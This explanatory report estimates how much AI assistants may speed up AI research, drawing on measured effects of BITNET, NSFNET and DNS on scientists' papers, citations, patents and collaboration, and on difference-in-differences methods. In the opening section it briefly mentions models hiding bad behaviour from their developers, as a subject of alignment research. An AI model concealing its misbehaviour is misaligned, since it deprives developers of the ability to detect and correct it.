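# What the measured effects of past research tools suggest about how much AI will speed up AI research

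## What research uplift means and how a tool's effect is measured

Research uplift is the factor by which a tool raises the amount of research done, compared with the same people and resources without it. The tools considered here are AI assistants, which are programs built on language models that write code, search the literature, draft text and increasingly run experiments. Companies that develop AI use these assistants in their own laboratories. If the assistants make AI researchers faster, AI may improve faster, which would make the next assistants better still. To forecast this effect, we need to estimate how much research speeds up when researchers work faster.

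The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, judged it unclear how much AI will speed up AI research. It cites a pilot study in which forecasting experts considered whether AI might soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They put the chance at 18 per cent in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

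Economists have also studied how earlier tools affected science. Two examples are BITNET, a 1980s computer network that universities joined, and AlphaFold, a program that took over one step of biologists' work by predicting the shapes of proteins. These tools were very different from an AI assistant, but some researchers got them before others did, so economists can compare the two groups. That comparison is hard to make for a tool that nearly everyone adopted at once.

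The forecast covers two kinds of research. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, for example through better training methods and better data for models to learn from. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. One project might test whether a model hides bad behaviour from its developers, and another might look for training that prevents it.

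A tool need not help safety and capabilities research equally. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe AI research as a sequence of choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Safety work (including alignment) goes through the same stages, but they suggest it may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. If a model conceals its misbehaviour, a researcher may not know whether a new method has worked.

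### Three levels of uplift

The word "uplift" has no agreed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, apply it to any rise in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has applied it to the change from one model version to the next. In discussions of research, much of the confusion comes from mixing three quantities:

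- **Task speed-up** is how many times faster a person does one kind of task, such as writing code, with the tool.
- **Researcher uplift** is the factor by which a researcher's whole useful output rises, counting all tasks.
- **R&D speed-up** is the factor by which a field or laboratory makes progress faster, counting compute and other inputs as well as labour.

Task speed-up can be much larger than researcher uplift. If a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 8 of them writing code, an assistant that doubles coding speed cuts those 8 hours to 4, and the week's work takes 36 hours. The task speed-up is 2, but the researcher uplift is 40/36, or about 1.11. Even if the assistant wrote the code instantly, the other 32 hours of work would remain, and the uplift would be only 1.25. Those 32 hours are a bottleneck, meaning a step or input that the tool does not improve and that limits the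 gain from the steps it does improve.

Now suppose the researcher's project lasts ten weeks: five weeks of work and five weeks of waiting while experiments run on the laboratory's computers. The assistant cuts the work to four and a half weeks but doesn't shorten the waiting. The project now takes nine and a half weeks, so doubling coding speed produces an R&D speed-up of about 1.05, or 5 per cent.

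These proportions are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several inputs that could hold back AI progress, including human labour, data and experimental compute, which is computing power used to try out ideas. Production functions, the equations that relate inputs to output, describe how far more of one input can make up for less of another. The best guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is that staff working four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast.

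Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also points out that "four times as productive" can mean either that every employee works four times as fast or that the company has four times as many employees. Redwood considers the extra speed much more valuable. This makes sense, since many steps in research have to be done in order and can't be split among more people.

The 40-hour example also leaves out the fact that people who get a faster tool change what they do with their time. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of an engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time needed for each piece of code. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and now produces four documents and eight pieces of code.

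The engineer's uplift is 33 per cent if measured on the old day's output, which would now take six hours instead of eight, and 50 per cent if measured on the new day's output, which would once have taken twelve hours instead of eight. METR shows that the gain in value lies between the two, provided that people divide their time sensibly. If value is the square root of documents times code, the gain is about 41 per cent. The range widens as the tool gets better. If AI makes coding five times faster, as METR supposes, the uplift is 67 per cent on the old tasks and 200 per cent on the new tasks, and the gain in value by the same formula is 124 per cent.

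Asking researchers how long their current work would have taken without AI tends to overstate how much AI helps them, because they do some of that work only because AI made it quick. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) gives the example of an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data, which would have taken a long time to build by hand but is not very important to the project.

### Comparing those with the tool and those without

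A before-and-after comparison cannot isolate a tool's effect, because other things change at the same time. The best way to isolate it is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the tool. Nobody ran such a trial when universities joined computer networks, so economists look for a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control gives some people a tool that others get later or never.

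The best-known natural experiment tested how a higher minimum wage affects employment. In the early 1990s, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not (Nobel Prize, *Popular information*, 2021). The economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants on the two sides of the border, using Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase. They found no effect on the number of employees.

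The calculation behind such a comparison is called difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it "arguably the most popular" design of its kind. It needs only four numbers. If one of two universities joins a computer network, for example, the four numbers are how many papers each university published in a year before that one joined and in a year after.

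| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A (joins) | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| University B (does not join) | 80 | 90 | +10 |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change at University B from the change at University A, which credits the network with 30 minus 10, or 20 papers. The increase of 30 papers at University A is too high an estimate by itself, because University B grew by 10 papers without any network. The gap of 40 papers between the two universities afterwards is also too high, because University A was larger to begin with.

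That answer assumes that A would also have grown by 10 papers had it not joined. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) calls this assumption parallel trends. The universities can differ in size or quality, since a fixed gap between them drops out of the subtraction, but without the network their paper counts must have changed by the same amount. The method also assumes that the tool has no effect before it arrives. If A's researchers held back papers to finish them with colleagues on the network, the "before" figure would be too low and the effect would look too large.

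Trends usually diverge because of selection effects, which are biases that arise when those who use a tool or join a study differ from those who do not. Suppose University A joined the network because the university was expanding, and its new laboratories would have added 25 papers anyway. The four numbers in the table would be the same, so the calculation would still give 20, but the network would have added only 5 papers.

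Economists therefore check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the tool arrived. This is useful, but Roth and colleagues warn that the check often lacks the statistical power to detect a difference that matters. Earlier data also cannot show whether a university joined just as its research output was about to change for other reasons.

Selection can push an estimate down as well as up. METR (2026) encountered this problem in an experiment that compared software developers' work with and without AI. Some developers would not take part if they had to do half their work without AI, even at 50 dollars an hour. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore left out the people and tasks for which AI probably helped most. Records of everyday AI use tend to push the estimate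 up, because people use AI where they expect it to save the most time.

Most tools reach different institutions in different years. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, study this pattern, called staggered adoption, in which each institution keeps the tool once it adopts it. Researchers can use late adopters as a comparison group for early ones. Late adopters are often a better comparison than institutions that never adopt, which may be unusual in other ways.

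Staggered adoption can also produce misleading estimates. Suppose University B joins the network some years later and its output rises from 90 papers to 110, with half of the increase due to the network. Over the same years, University A's output rises from 130 to 155 because its staff are still learning what the network is good for. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B would subtract 25 from 20 and conclude that the network reduced B's output by five papers, when it actually added ten. Roth and colleagues call comparisons between institutions that both already have the tool "forbidden". The standard regression for this kind of data includes them automatically, and economists have only recently developed methods that avoid them, so older studies of staggered adoption deserve some caution.

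### What the studies count

These calculations need a measure of scientific progress, which nobody can count directly. The OECD's *AI and scientific productivity* notes that people debating the subject switch between several meanings of productivity, including the number of outputs per scientist, the rate of important discoveries and the number of successful innovations. One of these can rise while another falls.

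The most common measure is the number of papers published. Papers are easy to count and the records go back a long way, but a count gives a minor result the same weight as a major one and depends on how researchers divide their findings into papers. Language models have made paper counts less reliable. Lepori, Andersen and Donnay argue in *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) that if AI makes publishable text easier to produce, more papers no longer imply proportionally more research. They cite evidence that researchers who use AI publish more often but concentrate more on established topics.

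Some studies use citations to try to weight papers by their influence. But citations take years to accumulate, vary greatly between fields, and go more often to papers that are already famous. Other studies use the quality of the journal, which is known as soon as a paper appears. But journal quality reflects the opinion of a few editors and referees, who can be wrong about any particular paper.

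New co-authors are a reasonable sign that a tool has helped people find one another, though their collaboration may produce nothing of value. Lepori and colleagues add that AI could reduce the need for colleagues who help with language or statistics, so co-authorship might fall while research continues as before. Patents are closer to practical use, but firms keep many inventions secret, file some patents mainly to obstruct competitors, and cannot patent most basic science.

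AI companies face a similar difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that coding is only part of the job.

AI research has an advantage over most sciences because its product can be tested. METR (2025) proposes measuring progress by growth in "effective compute", the computing power developers would have needed to match a new model using an older model's algorithms. If the new model used twice the computing power of the older one, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. The measure suits capabilities research but is of little use for alignment research, because a more powerful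 model may be no easier to trust.

### Adopters and the whole field

Even a perfect comparison on a perfect measure would give a tool's effect on those who got it, which can differ from its effect on the field. Difference-in-differences relies on one university's tool not affecting another university's results, but in science it often does.

Competition for limited space is one reason a tool's measured effect can differ from its effect on total output. Suppose a leading journal prints 100 papers a year, 50 from University A and 50 from University B. A gets a tool that improves its work, and the editors now accept 60 papers from A and 40 from B. A gains 10 papers and B loses 10, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 20 papers, even though the journal still prints 100. When B gets the tool too, the split may well return to 50 and 50. The papers might all be better than before, but a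 count of the journal's papers wouldn't show it.

Shared knowledge instead makes the comparison understate the tool's effect. If the tool gives University A 20 additional papers, and University B produces 5 more because its researchers learn from A's results, the comparison shows an effect of 15 papers even though the field gained 25.

Early adopters may also be unrepresentative. According to the Nobel Prize's account, when people can choose whether to take up what a natural experiment offers, the experiment measures the effect only on those whose behaviour it changed. Universities that adopt a tool first may have the most use for it, in which case the average gain will shrink as the tool spreads. For other tools, such as networks, the gain grows as more people join.

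A forecaster therefore cannot assume that everyone will gain as much as the first users did. The same holds inside an AI company, where the first team to get a good assistant may run many more experiments by taking computer time that other teams would have used. Once every team has the assistant, they all compete for the same computer time.

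## Early computer networks and scientific output

Before most universities had computer networks, scientists exchanged results with colleagues elsewhere by mailing data, subscribing to series of working papers and meeting at conferences. A few American universities could also use ARPANET, which the Department of Defense had started in 1969. In the Internet Hall of Fame's *ARPANET Envy Fueled BITNET Creation* (2019), Ira Fuchs of the City University of New York recalls envying the people who had it.

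In 1981 Fuchs and Greydon Freeman of Yale University linked their universities' mainframe computers by a leased telephone line, and this link grew into BITNET. According to *A Brief History of BITNET*, each computer stored the messages it received and forwarded them toward their destination. A university that wanted to join had to lease a line to an existing member, let a later member connect through it, and contribute storage and processing power. In return its staff got e-mail, file transfer, short instant messages and, eventually, nearly 3,000 discussion groups, including one for organic chemists. BITNET had no web pages and gave no access to large databases. It made written communication faster and cheaper but did not change the rest of a scientist's work.

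The Domain Name System (DNS) followed in 1984. Until then, every computer on the internet needed an up-to-date list of the names and numerical addresses of all the others. DNS replaced these lists with a shared directory of names, such as those ending in ".edu" for universities. DNS was not a research tool, but economists use the date a university registered its name as a sign that it had joined the internet.

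The US National Science Foundation (NSF) began a third network, NSFNET, in 1985 to give researchers access to five supercomputer centres, though they mostly used it for e-mail and file transfer. Much faster lines replaced the original ones in July 1988, according to Merit Network (2008), which ran the upgrade with IBM and MCI. NSF reports that the network grew from about 2,000 connected computers in 1986 to more than 2 million by 1993. BITNET peaked in 1991–92 with about 1,400 organisations in 49 countries, then lost members to the internet and closed in 1996.

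### Who connected first

Adoption of both BITNET and DNS started slowly, sped up and then levelled off. Top-ranked universities adopted them much faster. Nearly all of the top 25 American research universities joined BITNET within about five years and registered domain names within about two. Outside the top 50, only half the institutions in the same data ever joined BITNET. Winkler, Levin and Stephan (2009), in *The Diffusion of IT in Higher Education*, also studied a wider group of 1,348 colleges, universities and medical schools. They found that 81 per cent of research universities and medical schools had BITNET by October 1990, against 13 per cent of liberal arts colleges.

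Scientists at connected universities would therefore have published more than others even if the networks had been useless. Winkler and colleagues matched the networks' arrival at universities to surveys in which life scientists reported how many articles they had published. Scientists with access to BITNET or a domain name generally published more, but neither had a statistically significant effect once the analysis controlled for the university's research tier.

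The results within tiers are inconsistent. In the 2001 survey, scientists at top-tier institutions with an early domain name published 58 per cent more than those at top-tier institutions without one, but in the tier below, an early domain name was associated with significantly fewer publications. In the 1983 survey, BITNET had a positive effect at master's-level universities and the stronger liberal arts colleges. But that survey counted publications from April 1981 to April 1983, and the analysis treated any university that joined by December 1982 as connected, so many of the papers must have been finished before the network arrived. These estimates probably reflect differences between universities that were quick to adopt new technology and those that weren't, more than the effect of the technology itself.

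### BITNET and the output of life scientists

Three of the same economists then built a better dataset with Waverly Ding. *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2009) covers 3,771 life scientists at 430 American institutions between 1969 and 1993. For each scientist and year, the economists recorded the number of papers published, the average impact factor of the journals (a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited) and the number of new co-authors. They counted a scientist as having a network if the university had adopted it at least a year earlier.

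Ding and colleagues' regression predicts a scientist's output in a given year from the network and other factors, including the calendar year, field, career stage, past publications and university rank. It compares scientists with one another as well as with their own past, so it is not a pure difference-in-differences. They also ran versions that compared scientists only with their own past, and report largely consistent results for the networks.

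On average, neither network had a statistically significant effect on output. The estimate for BITNET was a gain of about 3.5 per cent, but the standard error is consistent with effects from a 2 per cent loss to a 10 per cent gain. The effects differed between university ranks. Asterisks in the table mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| University rank | Papers: BITNET | Papers: DNS | Journal quality: BITNET | Journal quality: DNS |
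|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 | +1% | −5% | +11%* | +11%* |
| 26 to 50 | +17%* | +15%* | +4% | +4% |
| Below 50 | +6% | +4% | −5%* | −4% |

The average scientist in the sample published 1.6 papers a year, so a gain of 17 per cent is about one additional paper every four years. The 6 per cent gain below rank 50 is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. The result for the top 25 is also imprecise, and the data are consistent with a 10 per cent gain there.

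These are effects of working at a connected university, whether or not the scientist used the network. If half the scientists at a university used BITNET and the others gained nothing, a 6 per cent average gain would mean a 12 per cent gain for the users.

BITNET raised women's output by 13 per cent and DNS by 9 per cent, while men's output did not change significantly. Women's gain in new co-authors from BITNET was 14 per cent larger than men's. Ding and colleagues suggest that electronic contact matters most to people who cannot easily travel or move. The quality of the journals women published in did not rise more than it did for men. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the new co-authors worked at lower-ranked institutions.

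BITNET appeared to raise output by 16 per cent for scientists 9 to 14 years past their doctorates, but to have no significant effect on output in the first eight years. In the same model, it reduced output by an estimated 17 per cent for scientists with more than 20 years' experience. Scientists in their first four years published in better journals, with journal quality rising by 11 per cent with BITNET and 14 per cent with DNS, and gained the most new co-authors.

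A network that nobody had to use seems unlikely to have made senior scientists publish so much less, and the regression tables suggest another explanation. Ding and colleagues left out the separate terms for career stage from the models that estimate effects by career stage. Even if BITNET did nothing, mid-career scientists would still publish more than beginners, and a model with no other way to account for this would attribute part of the difference to BITNET.

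The numbers fit this explanation closely. In the models that include career stage, scientists 9 to 14 years past the doctorate publish about 12 per cent more than beginners, and those more than 20 years past it publish about 21 per cent less. BITNET's apparent effects differ between the same groups by almost the same amounts, 13 per cent more and 19 per cent less. The career-stage results for output are therefore weak evidence that the network helped scientists at one career stage more than those at another.

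The models by university rank have the same gap, which casts doubt on the journal-quality results. Other things equal, scientists at universities ranked 26 to 50 publish in journals with impact factors about 8 per cent lower than those in the top 25, and scientists below rank 50 in journals about 15 per cent lower. The estimated effects of BITNET on journal quality fall by 7 and 15 per cent across the same ranks. The 11 per cent gain estimated for the top 25 may largely reflect that scientists there published in better journals anyway.

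The results for output by rank are more reliable. Scientists at ranks 26 to 50 normally publish only about 4 per cent more than those in the top 25, which is far too little to explain the gap between gains of 17 per cent and 1 per cent. Scientists below rank 50 normally publish about 5 per cent less, so the missing terms probably make BITNET's benefit there look smaller than it was. This problem does not affect the results for women, because that model includes a separate term for sex.

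### The same study a year later

Ding and colleagues published their final version in *Management Science* in 2010, as *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*. The sample had shrunk to 3,114 scientists (about a sixth fewer) at 314 institutions (about a quarter fewer). BITNET now had a positive effect on productivity across the whole sample, with larger gains for women and for scientists outside elite institutions.

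Two of the economists' universities publicised the figures. The University of Missouri–St. Louis (UMSL, 2011) reported that BITNET raised publications at the lowest-tier institutions by 18 per cent relative to the highest tier, and women's publications by 12 per cent relative to men's. The University of California, Berkeley, in *Access to IT helps female researchers more than males* (2011), reported a 19 per cent increase for women and no statistically significant gain for men. The number of new co-authors rose by 27 per cent for women and 13 per cent for men. The Berkeley release is less reliable because it gives the wrong sample size and wrongly states that BITNET had no e-mail. It also attributes an 18 per cent gain to women at non-elite universities, whereas UMSL's 18 per cent compares all scientists in the bottom and top tiers.

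The average effect may have changed less between the two versions than their wording suggests. The working paper's estimate was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and a modest gain would be consistent with both versions. The estimates for particular groups changed more. The lowest tier's gain from BITNET was only about 5 per cent larger than the top tier's in the working paper, but 18 per cent larger in the published article. The estimated gain for women rose from 13 to 19 per cent.

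The same economists studied the same networks over the same period, but they revised the sample and analysis to produce the new estimates. Standard errors describe the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty due to choices about whom to include and how to set up the regression, which mattered at least as much here. It would be unwise to base a forecast on the difference between 6 and 18 per cent. The larger gain for women is somewhat better supported because it appears in both versions, although Winkler and colleagues found no such gain in the survey data.

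### NSFNET and citations

Each university decided when to join BITNET, so selection effects may bias estimates of the network's impact. To reduce this problem, Goldstein (2024), in *Communication costs in science*, studied NSFNET, which universities joined through regional networks whose managers handled the connections. When a regional network joined NSFNET, its member universities gained access together, and individual researchers had little influence over the date.

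The working-paper version, Goldstein (2020), covers 108 of the 110 American universities that published the most, in 20 fields, from 1981 to 1999. Connecting to NSFNET raised citations per paper by 0.55, or about 10 per cent of the pre-NSFNET average of 5.65. The published article reports the same main result. The number of papers hardly changed. Goldstein interprets this as a change in the quality of papers or in how knowledge spread. Citation counts cannot distinguish between the two, because a paper may gain citations just by reaching more readers.

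Regional timing makes the comparison cleaner, but the two groups of universities still differed. The 45 that connected in 1986 already received 7.1 citations per paper, compared with 4.6 at the others. As the first section explained, a fixed gap does not bias the comparison if the trends are parallel. Goldstein tested the trends over one year before connection and found no significant difference. But citations per paper grew by an estimated 0.78 more at the early universities that year, which is larger than the 0.55 that Goldstein attributes to the network. The test was too imprecise to rule out a difference in trends big enough to explain the whole result.

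Goldstein therefore also let each university follow its own straight-line trend. The estimated effect of NSFNET then fell to 0.22 citations per paper, or about 4 per cent, and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. In another check, Goldstein assigned the regional networks random connection dates 500 times. About 6 per cent of these random sets of dates produced an effect as large as the one found with the real dates.

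A different analysis, which follows the effect year by year, gives a much larger gain. Citations began to rise two or three years after connection, and the average increase over the following decade was about 1.5 per paper, or 25 per cent. A gain of 4 to 10 per cent is a safer estimate, because 89 of the 108 universities had connected by 1987 and all of them had by 1991. With no unconnected universities left, the later estimates depend on comparisons between universities that already had the network, which Roth and colleagues call forbidden comparisons.

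NSFNET also changed which papers scientists cited. When two universities were both connected, the chance that one cited the other's work in the same field rose by about 8 percentage points, while the chance of a citation across fields fell by about 3 percentage points. This is contrary to the hope that networks would bring distant disciplines together. Goldstein attributes it to scientists' limited time to read, which leads them to choose more of what is closest to their own work once they can reach almost anything.

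### BITNET and patents

Counts of papers and citations may include work that nobody uses outside universities. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, looked instead at university-owned patents whose inventors lived within 15 miles of a university. They compared areas around universities that had joined BITNET with those around universities that would join later. Many comparisons were possible because the number of American universities on the network rose from 3 in 1981 to 365 in 1990.

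After a university joined the network, the surrounding area gained 0.3 university patents a year per 100,000 inhabitants, or 34 per cent of the average around connected universities after they joined. Most universities had few patents, and a handful of very active ones can pull such an average upwards. Wernsdorf and colleagues found a gain of about 11 per cent when they used a model that estimates proportional changes. That figure is probably more useful for forecasting research uplift, which is also a proportion.

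Almost all the additional patents were closely related to science, meaning that they cited a scientific article or another patent that did. The average university patent received 13 per cent fewer citations after BITNET arrived, but total citations still rose. The additional patents therefore had some value, though probably less than the rest.

The timing of these results is more convincing than Goldstein's. Patenting followed similar paths in both groups before BITNET and began to diverge the year after a university joined. To avoid the forbidden comparisons, Wernsdorf and colleagues also used only comparison universities that stayed off the network throughout the period, and the estimate was still 0.3. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 also encouraged universities to patent their research, but BITNET had an effect even at universities without an office for licensing inventions, which suggests that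 the Act does not explain it.

Company inventors with no university connection offer another check, because they could not use BITNET. If the local economy had been driving the increase, their patents should have risen too. The estimated change was less than 1 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, and Wernsdorf and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot exclude an increase of 0.3 patents per 100,000 people. Companies produced about 9 patents per 100,000 people. The upper end of the range is an increase of about 7 per cent, so a local boom that raised all patenting by 11 per cent would probably have shown up.

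### Which universities gained

The studies disagree about which universities benefited. In their working paper, Ding and colleagues found that output rose most at universities ranked 26 to 50 and did not rise significantly at the top 25. In their published article, they again found larger gains outside the elite universities. Goldstein divided universities into quarters by average faculty pay and found similar gains in the top three quarters but no significant gain in the lowest.

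The studies conflict partly because they define the bottom differently. Goldstein's lowest quarter consists of about 27 of the country's 108 top-publishing universities. Ding and colleagues would place most of these below rank 50, together with several hundred institutions that do far less research, so a university near the bottom of Goldstein's sample can be near the middle of theirs.

Differences in the outcomes measured explain more. At the top 25 universities, Ding and colleagues found no significant rise in the number of papers but a rise in journal quality, much as Goldstein found more citations but no change in output. Below rank 50, they found slightly more papers in slightly worse journals, and Goldstein found no gain in citations at the lowest-ranked universities. Strong universities may have used the networks to improve their papers or find more readers for them, while weaker ones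 used them to write more. The patents show a similar trade-off, since their number rose but each received fewer citations. Because there are doubts about the journal-quality figures, Goldstein's citation results are the main evidence that the top universities gained.

This explanation doesn't settle whether the networks increased the number of papers. Ding and colleagues found 17 per cent more papers at institutions ranked 26 to 50, while Goldstein found no increase across the 108 universities. Goldstein did not report paper counts by tier, so the average could hide a gain in the middle tier. Most of the 108 universities also had BITNET by the end of the 1980s, and a second network may have added little for people who already had e-mail.

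The two studies also count papers differently. Ding and colleagues credit every co-author with a whole paper. If two scientists who each wrote one paper alone now write the same two papers together, each scientist's count doubles, though the field still has only two papers. Goldstein divides each paper among the universities that share it, which removes most of this effect. In Ding and colleagues' data, the scientists at ranks 26 to 50 who published 17 per cent more also gained 13 per cent more new co-authors, so part of their higher output may be shared credit. Agrawal and Goldfarb's *Restructuring Research* (2008) likewise found that medium-ranked universities gained the most in engineering, largely by working more with top-ranked ones.

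Only middle-ranked institutions gained on at least one measure in every one of these studies of publications. Ding and colleagues suggest that scientists there had more to gain from outside contact because they had fewer colleagues and resources on campus than scientists at top institutions, while some at the lowest-ranked institutions were too isolated and poorly equipped to benefit. The patent results are consistent with this explanation. Almost all the gains came from universities outside densely populated areas. Gains were also larger at universities that already patented more than the median, but that difference was not statistically significant.

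## Early computer networks, collaboration and distance

Middle-ranked universities seem to have gained from early networks partly because their researchers found new partners. In the final version of their study, Ding and colleagues found that BITNET brought more new co-authors to scientists outside elite institutions than to scientists at elite ones. Wernsdorf and colleagues traced most of the additional patents to new teams of inventors. A forecaster needs to know whether such partnerships produce more research or only change who does it.

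### BITNET and joint papers in engineering

The most detailed evidence on partnerships comes from *Restructuring Research*, which covers 16,495 papers published in seven leading electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Agrawal and Goldfarb chose engineering because engineers were likely to adopt BITNET early and could use it to exchange data. The papers involved 270 American universities, or 36,315 possible pairs. For each pair and year, the economists recorded whether both universities had BITNET and whether their researchers published at least one paper together. They then compared how collaboration changed in pairs where both universities had joined with how it changed in the other pairs.

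Joint publishing between two universities rose by about 50 per cent once both had BITNET. The estimate fell to 40 per cent when Agrawal and Goldfarb controlled for changes in each university's engineering department, such as changes in research spending and doctorates awarded.

These percentages describe a very rare event. In an average year, 0.13 per cent of pairs published together in these journals, and about 99 per cent never did during the whole period. BITNET raised the yearly chance by 0.067 percentage points, or about seven more pairs publishing together for every 10,000 in which both members had it. (The 40 per cent appears to be this increase divided by the average number of joint papers, which is slightly higher than 0.13 per 100 pairs because some pairs wrote several.) Across all connected pairs and years in the data, this amounts to about 67 additional cases in total, counting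 a pair once for each year it published together.

A simpler comparison would greatly overstate BITNET's effect on collaboration. Pairs of universities that had both joined BITNET published together more than four times as often as other pairs, but most of that gap existed because universities that did more research joined sooner and joint papers were becoming more common anyway.

Agrawal and Goldfarb ran several checks on the remaining effect. Joint papers did not increase when only one university in a pair had BITNET, as they should have if universities had joined because they were expanding. Nor did they increase in the years before both had it. The economists also used a model that estimates proportional changes directly and found an increase of 37 per cent, but the standard error is consistent with anything from almost no effect to an increase of nearly 90 per cent.

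### How long the effect took

Joint publishing barely changed in the first year after both universities had BITNET. Most of the rise came in the second and third years, when the yearly chance of a joint paper was 0.06 to 0.07 percentage points higher than it had been well before adoption. The largest estimate, 0.15 points, is for five or more years afterwards, but it is based only on pairs that joined early, which may have had more to gain.

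Publication accounts for little of this delay, since the journals typically printed papers about six months after submission. Researchers also had to start using the network, agree on a project and do the work. Goldstein similarly found that citations began to rise two or three years after universities joined NSFNET, although patenting around BITNET universities began to diverge after only one year.

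An evaluation of BITNET after one year would therefore have found almost no effect on joint papers. The effects of AI assistants may appear sooner, because a researcher can use one even if no collaborator has one. But projects still take time to finish and publish.

The delay may also make the 40 per cent estimate too low, because the standard regression includes forbidden comparisons with pairs that already had BITNET. The problem is probably smaller here than in Goldstein's study, because about three in ten pairs still had at least one university without BITNET in 1990, when 45 of the 270 universities had not joined.

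### Partnerships between tiers

Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three tiers of 90 by NSF funding received. Partnerships between the top and middle tiers grew by 133 per cent, while those between two top-tier universities did not grow measurably. The 133 per cent is an average over few partnerships, since only 89 of the 8,100 top–middle pairs ever published together in these journals.

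The economists suggest that BITNET let universities divide up the work. Researchers at a top university might win the grant and run the expensive equipment, then send the data to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. The economists did not test this explanation directly. Their results were almost unchanged when they added each university's yearly NSF grants to the analysis. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that middle-tier universities were improving because the federal government had been giving them a larger share of research funding.

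Middle-tier universities also published more in total, by about one additional paper every four years, though this result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Total output did not change measurably in the other two tiers.

These results do not show that BITNET increased the total amount of engineering research, and Agrawal and Goldfarb say they cannot tell whether it did. They had no measure of the inputs to the papers, such as researchers' time. They also counted papers in a fixed set of journals with limited space, where one university's additional papers displace another's, as in the first section's example. The 40 per cent increase in joint papers is therefore not an estimate of research uplift at any of the three levels.

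### Why neighbours gained most

E-mail saves the most trouble for people who are far apart, so one might expect it to have helped distant universities most. The table shows how many more pairs of universities published together each year for every 10,000 pairs in which both had BITNET. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Distance between universities | All pairs | Top-tier with middle-tier |
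|---|---|---|
| Under 100 km | +35 | +142* |
| 100 to 500 km | +4 | +22* |
| 500 to 1,000 km | +1 | +14* |
| 1,000 to 3,000 km | +6* | +12* |
| Over 3,000 km | +13* | +23* |

Among top–middle pairs, the gain was at least six times as large within 100 km as at any greater distance. One such nearby pair is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University, both in the Boston area. Across all pairs, the estimated local gain was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though it was statistically significant when "local" was defined as within 250 km.

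Part of this pattern may arise because neighbours collaborate more to begin with. In the same data, doubling the distance between two universities went with about 28 per cent fewer joint papers, so a pair 50 km apart would write five or six times as many as a pair 2,000 km apart. If BITNET had raised every pair's joint papers by the same percentage, the gain at 50 km would still be five or six times the gain at 2,000 km. In the table it is 12 times as large, so neighbours may also have gained more in proportion, but by much less than the table suggests. It's safer to conclude that e-mail did not favour distant partners.

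Agrawal and Goldfarb's explanation is that e-mail complements meeting in person. Ideas for joint papers often come from unplanned conversations, which neighbours have more often. E-mail then helps them carry out the project between meetings. The economists draw on work by Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser (1998), who argued that electronic communication may be more valuable when people also meet.

In theory, better communication can make distance matter either more or less. People replace some meetings with messages, which makes distance less important. But they may also start more joint projects because each is easier to run, and those projects require some meetings. Tanya Rosenblat and Markus Mobius (2004) considered how easier communication lets researchers choose partners who share their interests instead of whoever is nearby. This would fit Goldstein's finding that NSFNET led scientists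 to cite more work from their own field and less from others.

Research on air travel also suggests that messages do not replace meetings. Christian Catalini, Christian Fons-Rosen and Patrick Gaulé found that scientists collaborated more after a low-cost airline opened a route between their cities, even though e-mail was already common by then.

### Long-run trends in distance

Trends over several decades are weaker evidence than the BITNET results because they have no comparison group, though they look more impressive. *Scientific Teams and Institutional Collaborations* (Adams, Black and colleagues, 2004) covers 2.4 million papers from 110 leading American universities. The mean distance between the universities on a paper rose from 77.7 miles in 1981 to 106.8 in 1990 and 159.4 in 1999.

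The mean distance can double without collaborators being any farther apart, because a paper with authors at only one of the 110 universities counts as zero miles. About 80 per cent of the papers were of this kind. If 10 papers out of 100 are joint work between universities 800 miles apart and the rest count as zero, the mean is 80 miles. If the number of joint papers rises to 20 over the same distance, the mean rises to 160 miles.

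This is close to what happened. *Multi-University Research Teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) used 4.2 million papers from 662 American universities to measure distance, but only between universities that did collaborate. In science and engineering, the mean distance rose only from 750 miles in 1975 to 800 in 2005, while the share of papers with authors at more than one university quadrupled to 32.8 per cent.

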